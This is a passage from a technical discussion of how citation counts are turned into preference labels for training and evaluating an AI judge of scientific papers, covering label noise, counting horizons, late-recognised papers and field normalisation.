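The absolute rule also means that a paper with fewer than eight citations can appear only as the less-cited paper in a pair. In fields where most papers collect few citations, few pairs will pass, which may be part of the reason mathematics has so few. The 720,341 pairs have 1,440,682 places, and some papers fill more than one, so at least 650,000 of the 2.1 million papers appear in no training pair.

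### Why some labels are wrong

The judge is meant to estimate the average number of citations a paper would collect, but the label comes from the number it actually collected. Label noise occurs when the paper with the lower average gets more citations by luck.

Papers published in two journals show how much citation counts can depend on something other than content. Larivière and Gingras (2009), in *The impact factor's Matthew effect*, found 4,532 such pairs by matching title, first author and number of references. The copy in the journal with the higher impact factor (a measure of how often a journal's articles are cited) averaged 11.9 citations, and the other copy averaged 6.33. The copy in the higher-impact journal had more citations in 43.6% of pairs and fewer in 22.2%. The rest were tied, mostly at zero.

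In physics the averages were 10.0 and 3.6, while in mathematics there was no difference. In a related study, *On the prevalence and scientific impact of duplicate publications* (2009), the same researchers found that the copy published first usually received more citations, even when they counted only three years of citations for each.

Scientific Judge's input doesn't include the journal a paper appeared in, so for the model these differences are noise. Spangher and colleagues reduce this problem by ranking papers against others from the same venue and year, but their labels therefore can't reflect any difference in quality between venues.

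Luck also affects the citation counts of arXiv papers. arXiv announces new papers in a daily list, roughly in order of submission, and some authors submit just after the deadline to get the top place in the next list. Haque and Ginsparg (2009) studied papers from 2002 to 2004 and separated these authors from those who reached the top by accident. Years later, the astrophysics papers that had reached the top by accident had a median citation count 44% higher than papers further down the list. The advantage was 38% in one area of particle physics and 71% in another.

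If the astrophysics boost applied equally to every paper, it would raise a paper from 30 citations to about 43. A pair with 43 and 30 citations passes both training rules, so one day at the top of a list could be enough to create a label. The effect may be smaller today because readers have more ways to find papers.

### How many labels are wrong

Suppose paper A can expect 40 citations and paper B 30, and that each count has a variance of m + m²/4, where m is the expected count. The m term is the ordinary variation in independent events. The m²/4 term represents luck that builds on itself, as when early citations attract later ones.

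A's variance is 40 + 400 = 440, and B's is 30 + 225 = 255. If the counts are independent, A's lead averages 10 citations with a variance of 695, or a standard deviation of about 26.4. B gets more citations than A if the lead falls more than 0.38 standard deviations (10/26.4) below its average. If the lead is normally distributed, this happens about 35% of the time.

A minimum gap removes many of these wrong labels, but also many correct ones. The table shows how three absolute gaps, applied without the relative rule, would affect 1,000 pairs like this one.

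| Minimum gap | Pairs left | Right labels | Wrong labels | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 648 | 352 | 35% |
| 8 citations | 777 | 530 | 247 | 32% |
| 32 citations | 258 | 202 | 56 | 22% |

The training threshold of 8 citations barely reduces the share of wrong labels for this kind of pair. The threshold of 32 cuts it to about 22%, but keeps only about a quarter of the pairs. Even a judge that predicted both expected counts exactly would disagree with that share of the remaining labels.

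SciJudgeBench as a whole should have fewer wrong labels than this, because many of its pairs contain papers whose expected citation counts differ more. With expected counts of 40 and 10, about 8% of labels would be wrong without a filter, and fewer than 1% with a gap of 32.

The model also supports using a relative rule. For an expected count of 4, the standard deviation is about 71% of the count. It falls to 52% at 40 citations and 50% at 400, and never goes below half. So if luck builds on itself in this way, a 30% lead among highly cited papers can easily be chance, and larger totals do little to make it more reliable. But the factor of one quarter is an assumption, and real papers may vary more or less.

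### What a wide gap costs

Discarding three-quarters of the pairs can lose little evidence. Without a filter, right labels outnumber wrong ones by 296 in the example, and chance would typically move that lead up or down by about 30. With a gap of 32, the lead is 146 and chance would typically move it by about 13. The lead is ten or eleven times the typical chance variation in both cases, so the 258 filtered pairs are about as informative as the full thousand, and training on them takes about a quarter of the computing time.

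More seriously, requiring a wide gap changes which papers the judge learns about. This requirement keeps 26% of the pairs with expected counts of 40 and 30, but 47% of those with 40 and 10. That shifts the training data towards easy comparisons, and no paper with fewer than 32 citations can be the preferred paper in a pair. Most real decisions are close, such as a choice between two reasonable proposals, and a judge trained on obvious winners has seen few examples like them.

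Requiring a wide citation gap can also make a judge overconfident. If the stronger paper in a pair has a 65% chance of getting more citations, it wins 78% of the pairs that remain after requiring a gap of at least 32. A Bradley–Terry model trained on those pairs would learn the 78% figure and be overconfident about new papers. This matters less for Scientific Judge, which names a winner without giving a probability.

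Tong and colleagues use the narrower gap for training and the wider one for the main test. This seems reasonable, since training can tolerate some wrong labels, while wrong labels in a test make a good judge look worse than it is. But it also makes the test easier than the training data. A pair with 60 and 40 citations can appear in training but never in the main test, so a high test score is weak evidence of accuracy on such pairs. Reporting accuracy separately for narrow and wide gaps would help.

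Another approach keeps the close pairs but gives them less weight. A builder could estimate from past papers how often a lead of 27 to 19 reflects a real difference, and label such a pair as, say, 60% likely to favour the first paper. This avoids a sharp cutoff between 26 to 18 and 27 to 19, but it needs a believable estimate of how much luck affects citations.

### Papers that appear in several pairs

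The same paper can appear in many SciJudgeBench pairs. A hundred papers from the same subcategory and month could form 4,950 pairs, so reusing papers is an easy way to get more training data. But those pairs contain much less information than 4,950 pairs with no paper in common.

Reusing a paper in many pairs also repeats any error in its citation count. Suppose a mediocre paper has 90 citations because a database merged it with a more famous one, and it appears in 20 pairs. It will probably win most of them, giving the judge many wrong labels that favour the same abstract. Very famous papers cause a similar problem even when their counts are correct, because they win every time and the model can memorise their titles.

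A limit on how often each paper appears would reduce both problems. Tong and colleagues report no limit for the training data, but they use each paper only once in their test on 2025 papers.

### Balancing positions and splitting the data

Each pair labels one paper A and the other B. If the builder usually lists the more cited paper first, the model can score well by always answering A. Choosing the order at random mostly fixes this, but in 1,000 pairs, chance alone would often put the more cited paper in one position about 515 times.

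Tong and colleagues balanced their main test exactly, with 500 wins for each position. They also tried to preserve the balance within each field and year. This is useful because if A won 60% of the physics pairs and 40% of the mathematics pairs, the total could still be even, but a model could beat chance by guessing A for physics and B for mathematics.

The last step is to separate the training data from the test data so that no paper appears in both. If the builder splits the list of pairs at random, the N-subjettiness paper, for example, might win six pairs in training and appear in a seventh in the test, where the model could pick it from memory. The builder has to split the papers before forming the pairs, or remove every pair containing a test paper from the training data.

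Tong and colleagues set aside a pool of 8,830 pairs that met the stricter gap rule and excluded every paper in it from training. They drew the 1,000 main test pairs from this pool, matching its mix of fields and years. Datasets that combine several sources need an extra check, because a preprint in the training data and its journal version in the test set would look like different papers. Zhu and colleagues removed duplicate pairs that arose when they linked their sources.

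## Choosing how long to count citations

Tong and colleagues want to judge a paper's impact, I(p), which is the sum of its expected citations over all future years, but any real count has to stop on some date. The date matters because papers collect citations at different speeds, so the paper with the most citations after three years can be far behind after ten.

### Comparing totals that never stop growing

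For some papers, the sum of expected citations over all future years may be infinite. Suppose a paper is expected to get 10 citations in its first year, 5 in its second, 3.3 in its third, and 10/t in year t. It will have about 52 citations after a century and 75 after a thousand years, and given enough time its total will pass any number. If both papers in a pair behave like this, both have infinite impact, and comparing the two values directly can't show which paper has more.

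Tong and colleagues therefore compare running totals. Write I_N(p) for the citations that paper *p* can expect in its first N years. Paper A has more potential impact than paper B if A's lead has a positive limit:

lim (N → ∞) [ I_N(A) − I_N(B) ] > 0

If paper A is expected to get 10 citations every year and paper B is expected to get 9, both totals are infinite, but A ranks higher because its lead grows by one each year. A also ranks higher if it is expected to get 30 more citations than B in the first year and the same number as B in every later year, because its lead stays at 30.

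Some pairs of papers still can't be ranked. Suppose A is expected to get one more citation than B in odd years and one fewer in even years. A's lead alternates between 1 and 0, so it has no limit. If instead A gets five more citations in the first year, B gets five more in the second, and they get equal numbers after that, A's lead has a limit of zero and the two are tied. The formal label in the paper is 1 if A has more impact and 0 otherwise, so a tie would be counted as a win for whichever paper was listed second.

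Tong and colleagues point out that the limit exists if, from some year onwards, one paper's expected yearly citations never fall below the other's. They consider this a mild assumption, and it probably holds for most pairs, though the limit could still be zero.

Nobody can observe a limit, so in practice the training uses I_N with a finite N. N varies from pair to pair because it is the age of the two papers on the day of the count. If the training counts date from about 10 December 2025, the date in the prompt, N is about 15 years for a pair from late 2010 and about one year for a pair from late 2024.

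### Three kinds of count

A snapshot count, which Tong and colleagues use, includes all the citations a paper has on the day the builder collects the data. A fixed-horizon count includes only those from the first *n* years after publication. A third option, citations per year, divides the snapshot count by the paper's age.

Snapshot counts are the easiest to get, because a database supplies one number per paper. A fixed-horizon count requires the date of every citing paper, and it excludes papers younger than the horizon. With a five-year horizon and data from December 2025, the newest usable papers would be from December 2020, so a judge would learn nothing about which newer machine-learning papers get cited.

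If two papers came out on the same day, the same one ranks higher under all three counts, as long as the fixed horizon equals their age. A snapshot therefore compares two papers fairly if they are the same age. Tong and colleagues describe their training pairs as coming from the same year or from similar publication windows, but two papers from the same year can be 11 months apart.

Two papers published in early January and early December 2024 might each get two citations a month. By December 2025, the first would have 46 citations after 23 months, and the second would have 24 after 12 months. The pair would pass the training rule, which requires a gap of at least 8 citations and at least 30% of the higher count, even though the papers differ only in publication date. If they had come out in the same months of 2010, they would have 382 and 360 citations. The gap would still be 22, but that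 is only 6% of the higher count, so the pair would fail the rule.

Differences in exposure are thus mostly a problem for recent papers. A judge could exploit them by learning to pick the older paper, since the prompt shows both publication dates. Matching papers by publication month is a simple remedy. Tong and colleagues do this in their test on 2025 papers, so the publication dates in a pair differ by at most 30 days. If citations are counted on 22 July 2026, a paper from 1 December 2025 has had 15% more time to collect them than one from 31 December. For papers from the first and last days of January 2025, the difference is about 6%.

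### When the winner changes

How long to count citations is still a choice even when publication dates match perfectly. Suppose papers A and B come out on the same day. A gets 20, 15, 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1 citations in its first seven years, while B gets 2, 5, 9, 13, 16, 18 and 18. The table shows the result of applying the training rule at the end of each year.

| Year | A's total | B's total | Gap | Gap as share of higher total | Label |
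|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 18 | 90% | A preferred |
| 2 | 35 | 7 | 28 | 80% | A preferred |
| 3 | 43 | 16 | 27 | 63% | A preferred |
| 4 | 47 | 29 | 18 | 38% | A preferred |
| 5 | 49 | 45 | 4 | 8% | dropped |
| 6 | 50 | 63 | 13 | 21% | dropped |
| 7 | 51 | 81 | 30 | 37% | B preferred |

Requiring a gap doesn't help here, because A's early lead is large and isn't due to luck. The relative gap is widest in the first year, when the count is the worst guide to the eventual winner. If A and B continue at 1 and 18 citations a year, the pair will pass the stricter rule for the main test from year nine, when B will lead by 117 to 53.

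In a dataset of snapshot counts, the label for a pair like this depends on when the papers came out. With counts from the end of 2025, A would win if both papers appeared at the end of 2021, but B would win if both appeared at the end of 2018. The judge's input includes the publication dates and today's date, so the judge could learn to favour fast uptake in recent papers and lasting use in old ones, which is a sensible way to predict current counts. But when Tong and colleagues use the judge to compare newly generated ideas, they give it no dates and ask it only to suppose that the two papers came out at the same time. It is unclear whether the judge would favour ideas like A or ideas like B.

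### Dividing by age

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, wanted a label for each paper on its own, partly because a binary preference discards information about how many citations a paper has. They took computer science papers from 2010 to 2024, collected citation counts on 10 March 2026, and divided each count *c* by the paper's age *a* in years:

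x = c / a

They then sorted the papers into five levels.

| Citations per year | Level |
|---|---|
| up to 0.3223 | Zero / Very Low |
| above 0.3223 and below 5 | Low |
| 5 to below 15 | Medium |
| 15 to below 40 | High |
| 40 or more | Very High |

A two-year-old paper with 30 citations scores 15 citations per year and counts as "High". A ten-year-old paper with 45 citations scores 4.5 and counts as "Low", even though it has 50% more citations. The older paper might also have had 30 citations at age two and gained 15 more since.

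Most papers don't collect citations at a steady rate, so dividing by age gives a score that depends on when the citations are counted. Paper A from the example above scores 17.5 after two years ("High") and 7.3 after seven ("Medium"). If it keeps getting one citation a year, it falls to "Low" in its twelfth year, even though its total is still growing. Paper B rises from 3.5 ("Low") after two years to 11.6 ("Medium") after seven. Very young papers can also score too low, because they have barely started to collect citations. Kale and colleagues left out papers from after 2024 for this reason.

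They also sampled papers so that publication years and levels were roughly balanced. This makes it harder for a model to predict the level from signs of a paper's age, such as the techniques it mentions. But the levels still mean different things in different years. A paper from January 2010 needed about 240 citations to count as "High", and one from January 2024 needed about 33. Their reward model is given a research goal and an idea but no date, so it can't directly correct for this. A fixed-horizon count avoids the problem because it compares every paper at the same age.

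### A model of citation histories

If citation histories followed a known curve, a builder could estimate a paper's final total from its first few years and use that estimate as the label. Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, proposed such a curve. They combined cumulative advantage with two other ideas: every paper's novelty fades, and papers differ in "fitness", meaning how strongly researchers respond to them. Together these give the total number of citations *t* years after publication:

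c(t) = m × ( exp[ λ × Φ( (ln t − μ) / σ ) ] − 1 )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as time passes. The constant *m* is the average number of references in a new paper, set at 30. Each paper has its own values for the other three parameters. λ is its relative fitness, μ determines how soon its citations arrive, and σ determines how widely they spread over time.

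As *t* grows, Φ approaches 1 and the total approaches m(e^λ − 1). A paper with λ = 1 will end up with about 52 citations, however quickly they come. If the model is right, every paper's total is finite, so there is no need to compare infinite sums.

The formula also shows how an early count can mislead, since it depends on both λ and μ, whereas the final total depends only on λ. For example, one paper might have λ = 1 and μ = ln 2, and another λ = 1.5 and μ = ln 8, with σ = 1 for both. The first paper has lower fitness, but its citations arrive sooner. It has 38 citations to the second paper's 18 after five years, and 47 to 43 after ten. After twenty years it is behind by 51 to 73, and the final totals are 52 and 104.

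Wang, Song and Barabási found the same pattern in real papers. They picked papers with λ close to 1 from *Cell*, *PNAS* and *Physical Review B*. The *Cell* papers had slightly more citations in the first few years and the *Physical Review B* papers slightly fewer, but by year 20 the totals had converged. When they instead picked papers with equal citations after two years, the totals steadily diverged.

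They also tested the model on *Physical Review* papers from the 1960s. They used each paper's first five years of citations to predict a range for its total 30 years after publication, and 93.5% of papers fell within their range. This is less impressive than it sounds, because uncertain forecasts have wide ranges. But three older models did far worse, underestimating more than half of the papers by over two standard deviations.

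In *Comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"*, Wang, Mei and Hicks (2014) repeated the analysis and found that the fitted values for 14.75% of papers were implausibly large, with λ above 10 and μ above 5. A λ of 10 implies about 660,000 citations. They concluded that the model predicted long-term citations less accurately than the short-term count did.

A paper whose citations are still rising after five years might be near its peak or might go on to rise far higher, and a model with three adjustable parameters can fit either outcome. In *Response to comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014), the model's creators blamed the errors on this kind of overfitting. They said that standard methods for discouraging extreme parameter values would prevent it, and that their model beat the simple approach with or without such a correction.

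A later test gives each side some support. Reia and Fontanari (2021), in *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited*, followed 4,669 physics papers, published from 1960 to 1968, for 50 years. They sorted the papers into four classes by the shape of their citation histories and fitted several models to the first ten years. For the fastest class, 36% of the papers, the best forecast was that a paper would never receive another citation. For the other three classes, the Wang–Song–Barabási model was clearly the best, but its average error in the slowest class was about 40%.

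That slowest class contained only 374 papers, but each had about a 60% chance of being among the top tenth by citations after 50 years. On average, these papers had received just 7% of their citations in the first two years, and at that point their counts were much like those of other papers. Reia and Fontanari conclude that short-term counts are essentially worthless for evaluating papers. That seems too strong, since the slower classes already had higher median counts after ten years. Their sample also excluded papers with fewer than ten citations in the first five years, so it can't show what happens to papers that start even more slowly.

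The model is probably more useful as a warning about preference pairs than as a source of labels for them. It needs several years of data for each paper, which recent papers don't have. But a builder could fit it to the papers in older pairs and drop any pair in which the less-cited paper seems likely to overtake the other.

### How well early counts predict later ones

*The Journal Impact Factor* (2018) reports that papers from 1985 received only 16% of their 30-year citations in the first two years in physics, 15% in biomedical research, 8% in the social sciences and 7% in psychology. A two-year count can still rank papers correctly when it includes only a small share of their citations. If every physics paper received exactly 16% of its 30-year citations in the first two years, a two-year count would rank them in the same order as a 30-year count.

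In *Assessing the varying level of impact measurement accuracy*, Abramo, Cicero and D'Angelo (2011) measured how much citation rankings change over time. They ranked 37,430 Italian publications from 2001 within each subject by their citations at the end of every year until 2008, then compared each ranking with the final one using a rank correlation.

| Subject | End of 2001 | End of 2002 | End of 2003 | End of 2004 |
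|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy and astrophysics | 0.595 | 0.910 | 0.965 | 0.980 |
| Biochemistry and molecular biology | 0.420 | 0.823 | 0.931 | 0.964 |
| Electrical engineering | 0.244 | 0.673 | 0.850 | 0.921 |
| Applied mathematics | 0.264 | 0.593 | 0.793 | 0.887 |

If we assume that the two sets of counts, suitably rescaled, follow a bell curve, we can use their correlation to estimate roughly how often the more cited paper in a pair stays ahead. With a correlation of 0.910, the paper with more citations at the end of 2002 would still lead in 2008 in about 87% of random pairs. With a correlation of 0.593, it would still lead in about 71%. Keeping only pairs with a wide gap should raise both figures.

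Abramo and colleagues judged two years of citations to be enough in biology, biomedical research, chemistry, clinical medicine and physics, and three years in engineering and earth science. They made an exception for mathematics, where about 10% of papers were still two or more classes away from their final position on a five-class scale after the third year, compared with 4.4% in physics.

These results probably make short counts look better than they are. The eight-year total includes the early citations, so the two rankings would agree somewhat even if early and late citations were unrelated. Eight years is also short for mathematics, where yearly citations were still rising when the study ended. Pairs of mathematics papers need a longer count than pairs of astronomy papers, and using one counting period for all of arXiv would make the labels least reliable in mathematics.

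*A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) describes other studies that found citation indicators change fairly little with how long citations are counted, though one argued that space research needs at least five years. Some of this work looked at researchers or institutions rather than single papers. A university's average covers thousands of papers, so those cited late and those whose citations drop off early largely cancel out. A preference pair has only two papers, so a slow start by one of them can reverse the label.

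Short-term citation counts may also measure a different kind of success from long-term counts. *Which percentile-based approach should be preferred for calculating normalized citation impact values* (2013) concludes that they capture only "transient" impact at the research front and miss claims that stay in use. It also finds that adding the journal's impact improves predictions of long-term citations. Developers could use journal impact to improve the labels of recent papers, but the labels would then partly reflect the journal's reputation, which isn't included in Scientific Judge's input.

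### Papers that succeed late

Some papers get few citations until decades after publication. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (2015), Ke, Ferrara and colleagues searched for such papers among 22 million from the natural and social sciences. Earlier researchers had set cutoffs, such as at least 250 citations, so the number of papers they found depended heavily on the cutoff. Ke and colleagues instead gave every paper a score, the beauty coefficient.

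To calculate it, draw a straight line on a graph of yearly citations, from the paper's first year (year 0) to its peak year. Write c_t for the citations in year *t*, t_m for the peak year and l_t for the height of the line. Then:

l_t = c_0 + t × (c_(t_m) − c_0) / t_m

B = sum from t = 0 to t_m of (l_t − c_t) / max(1, c_t)

A paper that stays far below the line for a long time gets a high score. If it has no citations in years 0 through 9 and 50 in year 10, the line rises by 5 a year, and B is 5 + 10 + … + 45 = 225. A paper whose yearly citations grow by the same amount each year scores zero, as does one that peaks in its first year.

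The scores are continuous, with no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. One physics paper from 1951 received few citations until 1994, peaked in 2000 and scored 1,722. Karl Pearson's 1901 statistics paper received few citations for more than a century. The 1935 paradox paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen also ranks near the top in physics, so even a very well-known author's paper can be ignored for decades. Many of the highest-scoring papers became influential in a discipline other than their own.

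The vast majority of papers have low scores, so extreme cases like these will affect few preference pairs. But papers with ordinary scores can also lose on an early count. Paper B in the seven-year example, whose yearly citations rose from 2 to 18, has an ordinary beauty coefficient of about −0.2, yet it loses to A for four years. Ordinary slow growth will probably cause many more misleading labels than dramatic rediscoveries.

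Physics, chemistry and mathematics produced top sleeping beauties at higher rates than other fields, and SciJudgeBench consists mainly of physics. Most of these papers could not have been identified from anything in their first years. Wang, Song and Barabási acknowledge that their model cannot account for such papers, including Erdős and Rényi's work on random graphs, whose citations rose sharply four decades later when network science emerged.

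### Novel work and the cost of waiting

Late recognition seems to be more common for unusual work, which makes it more damaging than if it were random. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against novelty in science*, treated a paper as novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had combined. They applied this measure to 1,056,936 research articles from 2001, in all disciplines, and tracked the articles' citations over time.

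Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found strong evidence that novel papers gain recognition late. When citations were counted over a short period, novel papers were less likely to be among the most cited. They also tended to appear in journals with lower impact factors than expected. The researchers warn that funders who rely on short-term citations may be biased against "high risk/high gain" research. An AI judge trained on short-term counts could pick up the same bias. However, the study measured novelty by unfamiliar combinations of referenced journals, which is only one kind of novelty, and a paper can combine distant journals without having an original idea.

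For high-risk work, the labels can also differ from the formal target no matter how long citations are counted. Suppose a safe paper always gets 50 citations, while a risky one has a 5% chance of getting 2,000 and otherwise gets 10. The risky paper gets about 110 citations on average, so it has more than twice the potential impact under Tong and colleagues' definition. Yet the safe paper gets more citations 95% of the time, so 95% of the labels rank it higher. A judge rewarded for matching labels should therefore choose the safe paper, even with a perfect count over all time, because the labels teach it which paper *usually* gets more citations rather than which gets more on average.

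### Training on several horizons at once

Li and Jacobson trained their citation predictor, MIRAI, to predict a paper's citation count after one, two, three, four and five years, rather than choosing a single horizon. They counted citations among 2,976,125 arXiv papers, leaving out citations from outside arXiv. The model predicts the counts on a logarithmic scale so that a few very large ones don't dominate training.

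Papers too young to have a five-year count still contribute the shorter ones. In the version trained for a test on 2021 papers, a paper from 2014 supplies all five counts, a paper from May 2018 supplies the first two, and a paper from May 2019 supplies only the first. Write L_n for the average squared error on the *n*-year count, calculated over the papers that have one. The model minimises:

L = (L_1 + L_2 + L_3 + L_4 + L_5) / 5

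The five-year error has the same weight as the one-year error, although fewer papers contribute to it. The model can therefore learn about recent topics from short-term citation counts and about lasting use from long-term ones.

The predictions got better as the horizon got longer, even though the distant future is usually harder to predict. Li and Jacobson explain that short counts are noisier because researchers have had little time to read a paper and build on it. Ties probably contribute too, since many papers have zero or one citation after a year, and no model can put them in a meaningful order.

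For papers from early 2021, MIRAI's correlation is 0.62 for five-year citations and 0.47 for five-year PageRank, which gives more weight to citations from papers that are central in the citation network. By the same rough conversion as before, MIRAI would rank about 72% of random pairs correctly by citations and 66% by PageRank. These accuracies aren't comparable with Scientific Judge's, because the random pairs have no minimum gap and can mix fields. PageRank may be closer to real influence, but it depends on who later cites the citing papers, and an abstract contains few clues about that.

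MIRAI also beat two general language models at ranking 62,555 papers from early 2024 by their two-year citations. Its correlation was 0.58, compared with 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.31 for Hermes 3. Li and Jacobson deliberately chose old models whose training data ended before the papers appeared, so the result is weak evidence about how MIRAI compares with today's best models. It does suggest that training on citation records adds something these models had not learned from general training text.

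The same approach could work for preference pairs. A developer could label each pair at several horizons and state the horizon in the prompt, for example by asking "Which paper will have more citations after three years?" The judge could then learn that paper A has more citations after three years but paper B has more after seven, without inferring the horizon from the dates. A developer who wanted ideas of lasting value could ask about the longest horizon in the training data.

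### What a count from July 2026 can test

For their test on 2025 papers, Tong and colleagues used citation counts from 22 July 2026. The papers were then about 7 to 19 months old, short of the two to three years that Abramo and colleagues considered sufficient outside mathematics. The test is useful evidence about which papers researchers take up quickly, but it is weak evidence about long-term impact.

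The minimum gap biases the test further towards papers that gain citations quickly. In computer science and physics, the winner must lead by at least 32 citations, so every winning paper had collected 32 or more within 19 months. In mathematics, Tong and colleagues lowered the threshold to 12 and still found only 104 of the 200 pairs they would have accepted. Slow-starting papers like those Reia and Fontanari describe could hardly win a pair in this test and could easily lose one.

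Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some papers become influential late and suggest modelling how citations develop over time. Older papers have had longer to collect citations, but a language model may have memorised their later success. Using papers from 2025 reduces that risk but leaves less time for citations to build up. The simplest remedy is to wait. Anyone with the 904 test pairs and the judge's saved answers could recount the citations in 2030 and see how many winners had changed.

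## Matching papers by subfield

Two papers of the same age can have very different citation prospects, because researchers in some fields cite far more than in others. *Universality of citation distributions* (Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano, 2008) reports that papers from 1999 had collected an average of 38.7 citations in developmental biology, 23.8 in astronomy, 6.0 in mathematics and 5.7 in aerospace engineering. If a builder paired papers from all fields at random, a judge could do well just by choosing biology over mathematics.

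### Why some fields cite more

The number of researchers in a field has little effect on the average number of citations per paper. If a field publishes 1,000 papers a year with 20 references each, it produces 20,000 citations. A field ten times as large produces 200,000, but they are spread over ten times as many papers, so the average is the same. Radicchi and colleagues found very little correlation between a field's size and its average. The most cited papers in a large field can still receive more citations than those in a small one, because more people could cite them.

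Althouse, West and colleagues (2008), in *Differences in Impact Factor Across Fields and Over Time*, looked for the causes in the average impact factor of each field's journals, which is the number of citations that papers from the previous two years receive in one year. They wrote it as a product:

average impact factor = α × c × p × v

Here α is the number of papers published this year divided by the number published in the previous two years, so it measures growth. The average paper has *c* references. A share *p* of them are to work from the previous two years, and the database covers a share *v* of that work.

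| Field (2004) | α | c | p | v | Average impact factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular and cell biology | 0.515 | 45.8 | 0.205 | 0.803 | 4.76 |
| Physics | 0.543 | 24.0 | 0.167 | 0.783 | 1.91 |
| Computer science | 0.717 | 17.2 | 0.193 | 0.266 | 0.63 |
| Mathematics | 0.512 | 18.5 | 0.085 | 0.552 | 0.56 |

The product is only approximate, since fields also cite each other, but it explains most of the roughly 8.6-fold gap between molecular biology and mathematics. Molecular biologists' reference lists are 2.5 times as long as mathematicians', recent work makes up 2.4 times as large a share of them, and the database covers 1.5 times as much of that work. In computer science, only about a quarter of recent references go to journals in the database, which leaves out much of what appears at conferences. If the database covered computer science as well as it covers physics, the average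 for computer science would be about 1.9, almost the same as for physics.

Across fields, coverage accounted for 50% of the variation that the four factors explained, the length of reference lists for 27%, the speed of citation for 20% and growth for only 3%. Marx and Bornmann (2014), in *On the causes of subject-specific citation rates in Web of Science*, go further and argue that citing habits hardly matter. In their data, almost all disciplines had reference lists of similar length, but in 2000 the database could link an average of 16.9 references per paper to a record in the natural sciences and only 1.7 in the humanities. Their disciplines are very broad, though, and grouping mathematics with biology under natural sciences hides the difference shown in the table above.

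Coverage can vary a lot between fields, even within one university. *A Review of Theory and Practice in Scientometrics* (2015) describes a study of Delft University in which the Web of Science covered under 30% of the references in architecture and in technology, policy and management, but 70% to 80% in applied science. These differences don't measure the research itself. Coverage also depends on which citations are counted. Li and Jacobson count only citations from arXiv papers, which probably puts fields that post little to arXiv at a disadvantage.

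### Dividing by the field average

Field normalisation corrects for such differences by dividing a paper's citations, *c*, by the average for papers from the same field and year, c_0:

c_f = c / c_0

A paper with 30 citations in a field where the average is 40 has a normalised count of 0.75, while a paper with 12 citations in a field where the average is 4 has a normalised count of 3. The first paper has more citations but a lower normalised count, so the two measures would give this pair opposite labels.

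Radicchi and colleagues found that citations divided by the average followed nearly the same curve in each of the 14 disciplines they studied. On that curve, a paper with a score of 3 is in about the top 6% of its field, and one with a score of 0.75 is in about the top 38%. They also ranked all the papers together and checked what share of each discipline reached the top 20%. The standard deviation of these shares was 12.4 percentage points with raw counts and 1.15 with normalised counts, compared with 1.09 expected from chance alone.

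*Universality of citation distributions revisited* (Waltman, van Eck and van Raan, 2011) reported a larger test, of about 750,000 papers in 184 fields, with less favourable results. If normalisation made all fields equal, about 10% of the papers in each field would be among the top 10% overall. The share was below 9% or above 11% in 55 fields, compared with about 13 expected by chance. It ranged from 7% in crystallography to 14% in research on paper and wood. The largest deviations were mostly in fields with few citations, and the differences were larger when citations were counted over three years rather than ten. Part of the disagreement with the earlier study comes from uncited papers, which that study left out. Without them, only 23 of 176 fields fell outside the 9–11% range.

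Waltman and colleagues still favour dividing by the average. In some fields a few papers may really have far more influence than the rest, and forcing every field to have the same citation distribution would take credit away from those papers. Normalised labels for preference pairs are therefore much fairer than raw ones but still slightly favour some fields, particularly when the counts are recent.

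If both papers in a pair come from the same field and year, normalisation divides both counts by the same number, so it can't change which paper wins. It can still change which pairs meet a minimum gap. Tong and colleagues require a lead of at least 8 citations in every field. Using the 1999 averages, this lead is about a third of the average in astronomy but 1.3 times the average in mathematics. On the shared curve, roughly two-thirds of cited astronomy papers have 8 or more citations, compared with a fifth of cited mathematics papers. A gap set as a fraction of the field's average would keep more mathematics pairs, but their labels would be noisier because the counts are smaller.

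Other methods correct for citing habits without assigning papers to fields. Leydesdorff and Opthof (2010), in *Normalization at the field level*, recommend fractional counting, in which a citation from a paper with 50 references counts as 1/50 and one from a paper with 20 counts as 1/20. According to *Source normalized indicators of citation impact* (2012), the reasoning behind such methods is that long reference lists are the main cause of high citation rates. The results of Althouse and colleagues suggest that list length is only part of the cause, so a better version would count only recent references that are in the database. The choice of method may not matter much, since *A systematic empirical comparison of different approaches for normalizing citation impact indicators* (2013) found relatively small differences in how well the approaches it tested corrected for citation practices.

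### Where a subfield begins and ends

Dividing a paper's citation count by its field's average requires deciding what the field is. Suppose a paper has 20 citations, and the average is 10 in its discipline, 20 in its subfield and 40 in its topic. Its score is then 2, 1 or 0.5, so the same paper can be above average, average or below average. *Creativity in Science and the Link to Cited References* (2018) notes that Zitt, Ramanana-Rahary and Bassecoulard described this instability in 2005 and compared it to a fractal, a shape that shows new detail at every scale. Pairing papers by subfield raises the same problem, because which papers can be paired depends on where the subfield's boundary is drawn.

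| Basis for subfields | Number of groups | Can it place a new idea? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal categories | About 250 in Web of Science | No | Broad journals mix many fields |
| arXiv categories | 150 in SciJudgeBench | Yes, if someone picks a category | Large categories contain many topics |
| Citation clusters | About 4,000 to 118,000 | Only with a reference list | Later citations help draw the boundaries |
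| Text embeddings | No fixed groups | Yes | Any similarity cutoff is arbitrary |

Journal categories are the oldest solution and probably the worst for this purpose. They can't identify the subject of a paper in *Nature* or *PLOS ONE*. Citation rates also differ widely within single medical categories, as *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* describes. *Algorithmically generated subject categories based on citation relations* (2017) cites a comparison by Klavans and Boyack, who found journal schemes less accurate than clusters of papers that cite each other.

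Authors choose arXiv categories when they submit a paper, so the categories are available immediately and reflect what the authors think the paper is about. But the size of the categories is a problem, because the 2.1 million training papers fall into only 150 subcategories. The average subcategory has 14,000 papers, and the most popular have many more.

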